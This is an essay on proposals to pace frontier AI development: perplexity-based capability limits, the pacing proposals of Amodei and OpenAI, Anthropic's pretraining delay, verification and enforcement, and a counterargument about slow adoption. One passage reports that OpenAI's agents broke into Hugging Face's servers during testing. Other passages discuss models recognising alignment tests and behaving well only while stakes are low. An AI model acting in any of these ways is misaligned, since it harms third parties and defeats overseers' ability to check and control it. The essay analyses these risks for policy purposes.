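Any agreement about pace needs a measure of capability that different developers can share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular uses. The model reads a passage one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p(i) is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has N tokens, then

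log-perplexity = −(1/N) · [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)]

A lower log-perplexity is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, which in this case is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI tests its models on a snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of their training. Pachocki links these levels to the abilities that appeared. The middle column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

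| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

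Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year when one at about 0.76 began to solve them in quick succession. He thinks a similarly abrupt change could come as early as 2027 in research on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough for developers to use the full acceleration safely. He also expects alignment tests to become less reliable and models to recognise them more often.

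He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would set a concrete milestone for this, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and set the next limit once they reached it.

The forecast for 2027 rests on an analogy that may not hold. A model can work through a proof without running experiments, but a new training method has to be tested in experiments that take time and computing power. Pachocki acknowledges this difference and replies that researchers in the field have also overlooked simple ideas for years. His case for a limit does not depend on the date, since the limit would apply whenever a model reached the agreed level.

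A more serious objection is that perplexity misses most of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, since written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart. Yet Epoch's index rose by 24 points just from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A limit on perplexity alone would have permitted nearly all of that progress, and developers who reached the limit would have a reason to seek more gains that don't lower perplexity.

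Scores from different developers are also hard to compare because their models may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the sum in the formula is 80 for both, the first model scores 0.8 and the second 1.0. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a correction. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring per byte instead of per token. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test set and way of dividing text, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Two companies can therefore compare scores if they cooperate, but Suleyman calls the access to OpenAI's test set a special case.

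Even on the same test, a model with lower perplexity is not necessarily better. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, presents evidence against relying on perplexity to choose between models. The score is an average, so a model might improve slightly on 999 easy tokens and get worse on the one that determines whether a program works. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how it took the measurements. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out text to test on.

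Perplexity still seems useful as one measurement among several. It can reveal progress in a base model before anyone knows what the finished model can do, and a company can publish it without describing its methods. It would work best as a trigger for closer testing, alongside separate limits on what models can do once training is finished.

### Letting control set the pace

Control cannot fall far behind capability if capability may grow only as fast as people learn to control it. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a version of this in November 2026. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques and people's own capabilities grow. They also want the requirements at the first threshold to focus on monitorability. OpenAI hopes that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind their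 competitors, and complains that it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wanted evaluators inside companies, coordination between developers in democratic countries, and cooperation with China where possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

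Under his proposals, regulators could block the training or use of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety research. At 10,000 independent tasks a day, 14 days without a failure would support a failure rate of at most 1 in 47,000, and 90 days would support 1 in 300,000. Either wait gives staff time to find common faults but is too short to rule out rare ones.

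### What Anthropic delayed

The same essay announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks". Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that the company needs time to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. He says no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

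Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models in addition to delaying pretraining. But Anthropic had released updates to its Mythos and Fable models on 9 November, and Tech Trenches says the pause covers only some newer models, until the company has better safeguards against misuse. The pretraining delay does not withdraw or slow any model already in use.

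According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. This makes it more credible that the company postponed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. It also suggests that Anthropic decided on the delay before Amodei presented it as a step towards his proposed law.

In the doubling example, a single six-week delay leaves capability about 21 per cent lower at any later date than it would have been without the delay. After two years, the ratio of capability to oversight capacity would be 12.6 instead of 16, but it would still grow at the same rate. How Anthropic uses the time could matter more. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal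 systems. If those people stay in those roles, control may improve faster than before, though the company has published no data over time that would show this.

### The number, the verifier and the enforcer

None of these proposals can work as a limit until somebody chooses a number. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki names neither a first limit nor a date. The number is hard to choose because nobody knows which abilities will appear at the next level. If developers set the limit at 0.70 and a dangerous ability appears at 0.72, models will gain the ability before they reach the limit. If it appears at 0.60, developers may have given up useful systems unnecessarily. They also have to define good enough monitoring, which requires the kind of measurement that is lacking for control.

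A limit expressed in words causes a different problem, because people can disagree about whether a company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the later evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

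Someone also has to check the numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he argues in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. A verifier could resolve much of this conflict by reading the evidence in confidence and publishing only whether the company is within the limit. The public would then have to trust the verifier, so the company should not appoint it.

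Perplexity scores would also need checking, since a developer could lower its score by training on the test text. An outside body would have to keep that text secret and run the test itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that risk reports are easier to manipulate, because it is hard to write requirements that a determined company could not satisfy on paper. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when its delayed pretraining would otherwise have begun, or when it does begin.

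Enforcement depends on governments, and the two most important, those of the United States and China, have shown little enthusiasm. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September proposal, but Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Without a law, any developer can leave an agreement as soon as it thinks a rival has done so.

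Amodei says the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of their Chinese rivals. If American companies halved their pace for a year while Chinese developers kept theirs, the Americans would lose six months of progress, which is between half and all of that lead. This is a strong reason to include China in any long agreement, but a weaker objection to a short delay or to rules that direct more effort to safety without slowing anyone much.

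### The case that people have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the race between capability and control will be so close. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in weeks, but a hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on one. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so they don't use the word to mean minor.

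If adoption is slow, people have time to find a system's faults before many depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. They treat deception as an engineering problem for developers to solve along the way. Their approach is weakest against a system that behaves well only while the stakes are low, because such a system would pass every stage they describe.

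They later narrowed the disagreement in a joint article of November 2025 with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of extremely rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrive, and that alignment is still unsolved. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether such a burst is likely soon, and METR's work at Anthropic bears directly on that question.

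Some evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but even a much smaller productivity gain would suggest that something other than individual speed is limiting progress.

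The year's accidents count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the most serious ones happened during testing inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and this did not depend on Hugging Face adopting them. Developers also have no slow period of adoption, since their staff start using a new model before any customer can. The acceleration METR found comes from that use. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security measures limited the damage and that METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. Both points are fair, but developers still lack the years of gradual experience that a hospital might have.

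Even for a hospital, slow adoption gives more time to learn about AI in general than about any one model. If a hospital took three years to introduce a system for checking prescriptions, the lead on Epoch's index would change about 22 times at the median rate. The hospital would learn most in that time by testing its own safeguards, such as limits on what the system may change and checks that catch a wrong dose, because it can keep those safeguards when it replaces the model.
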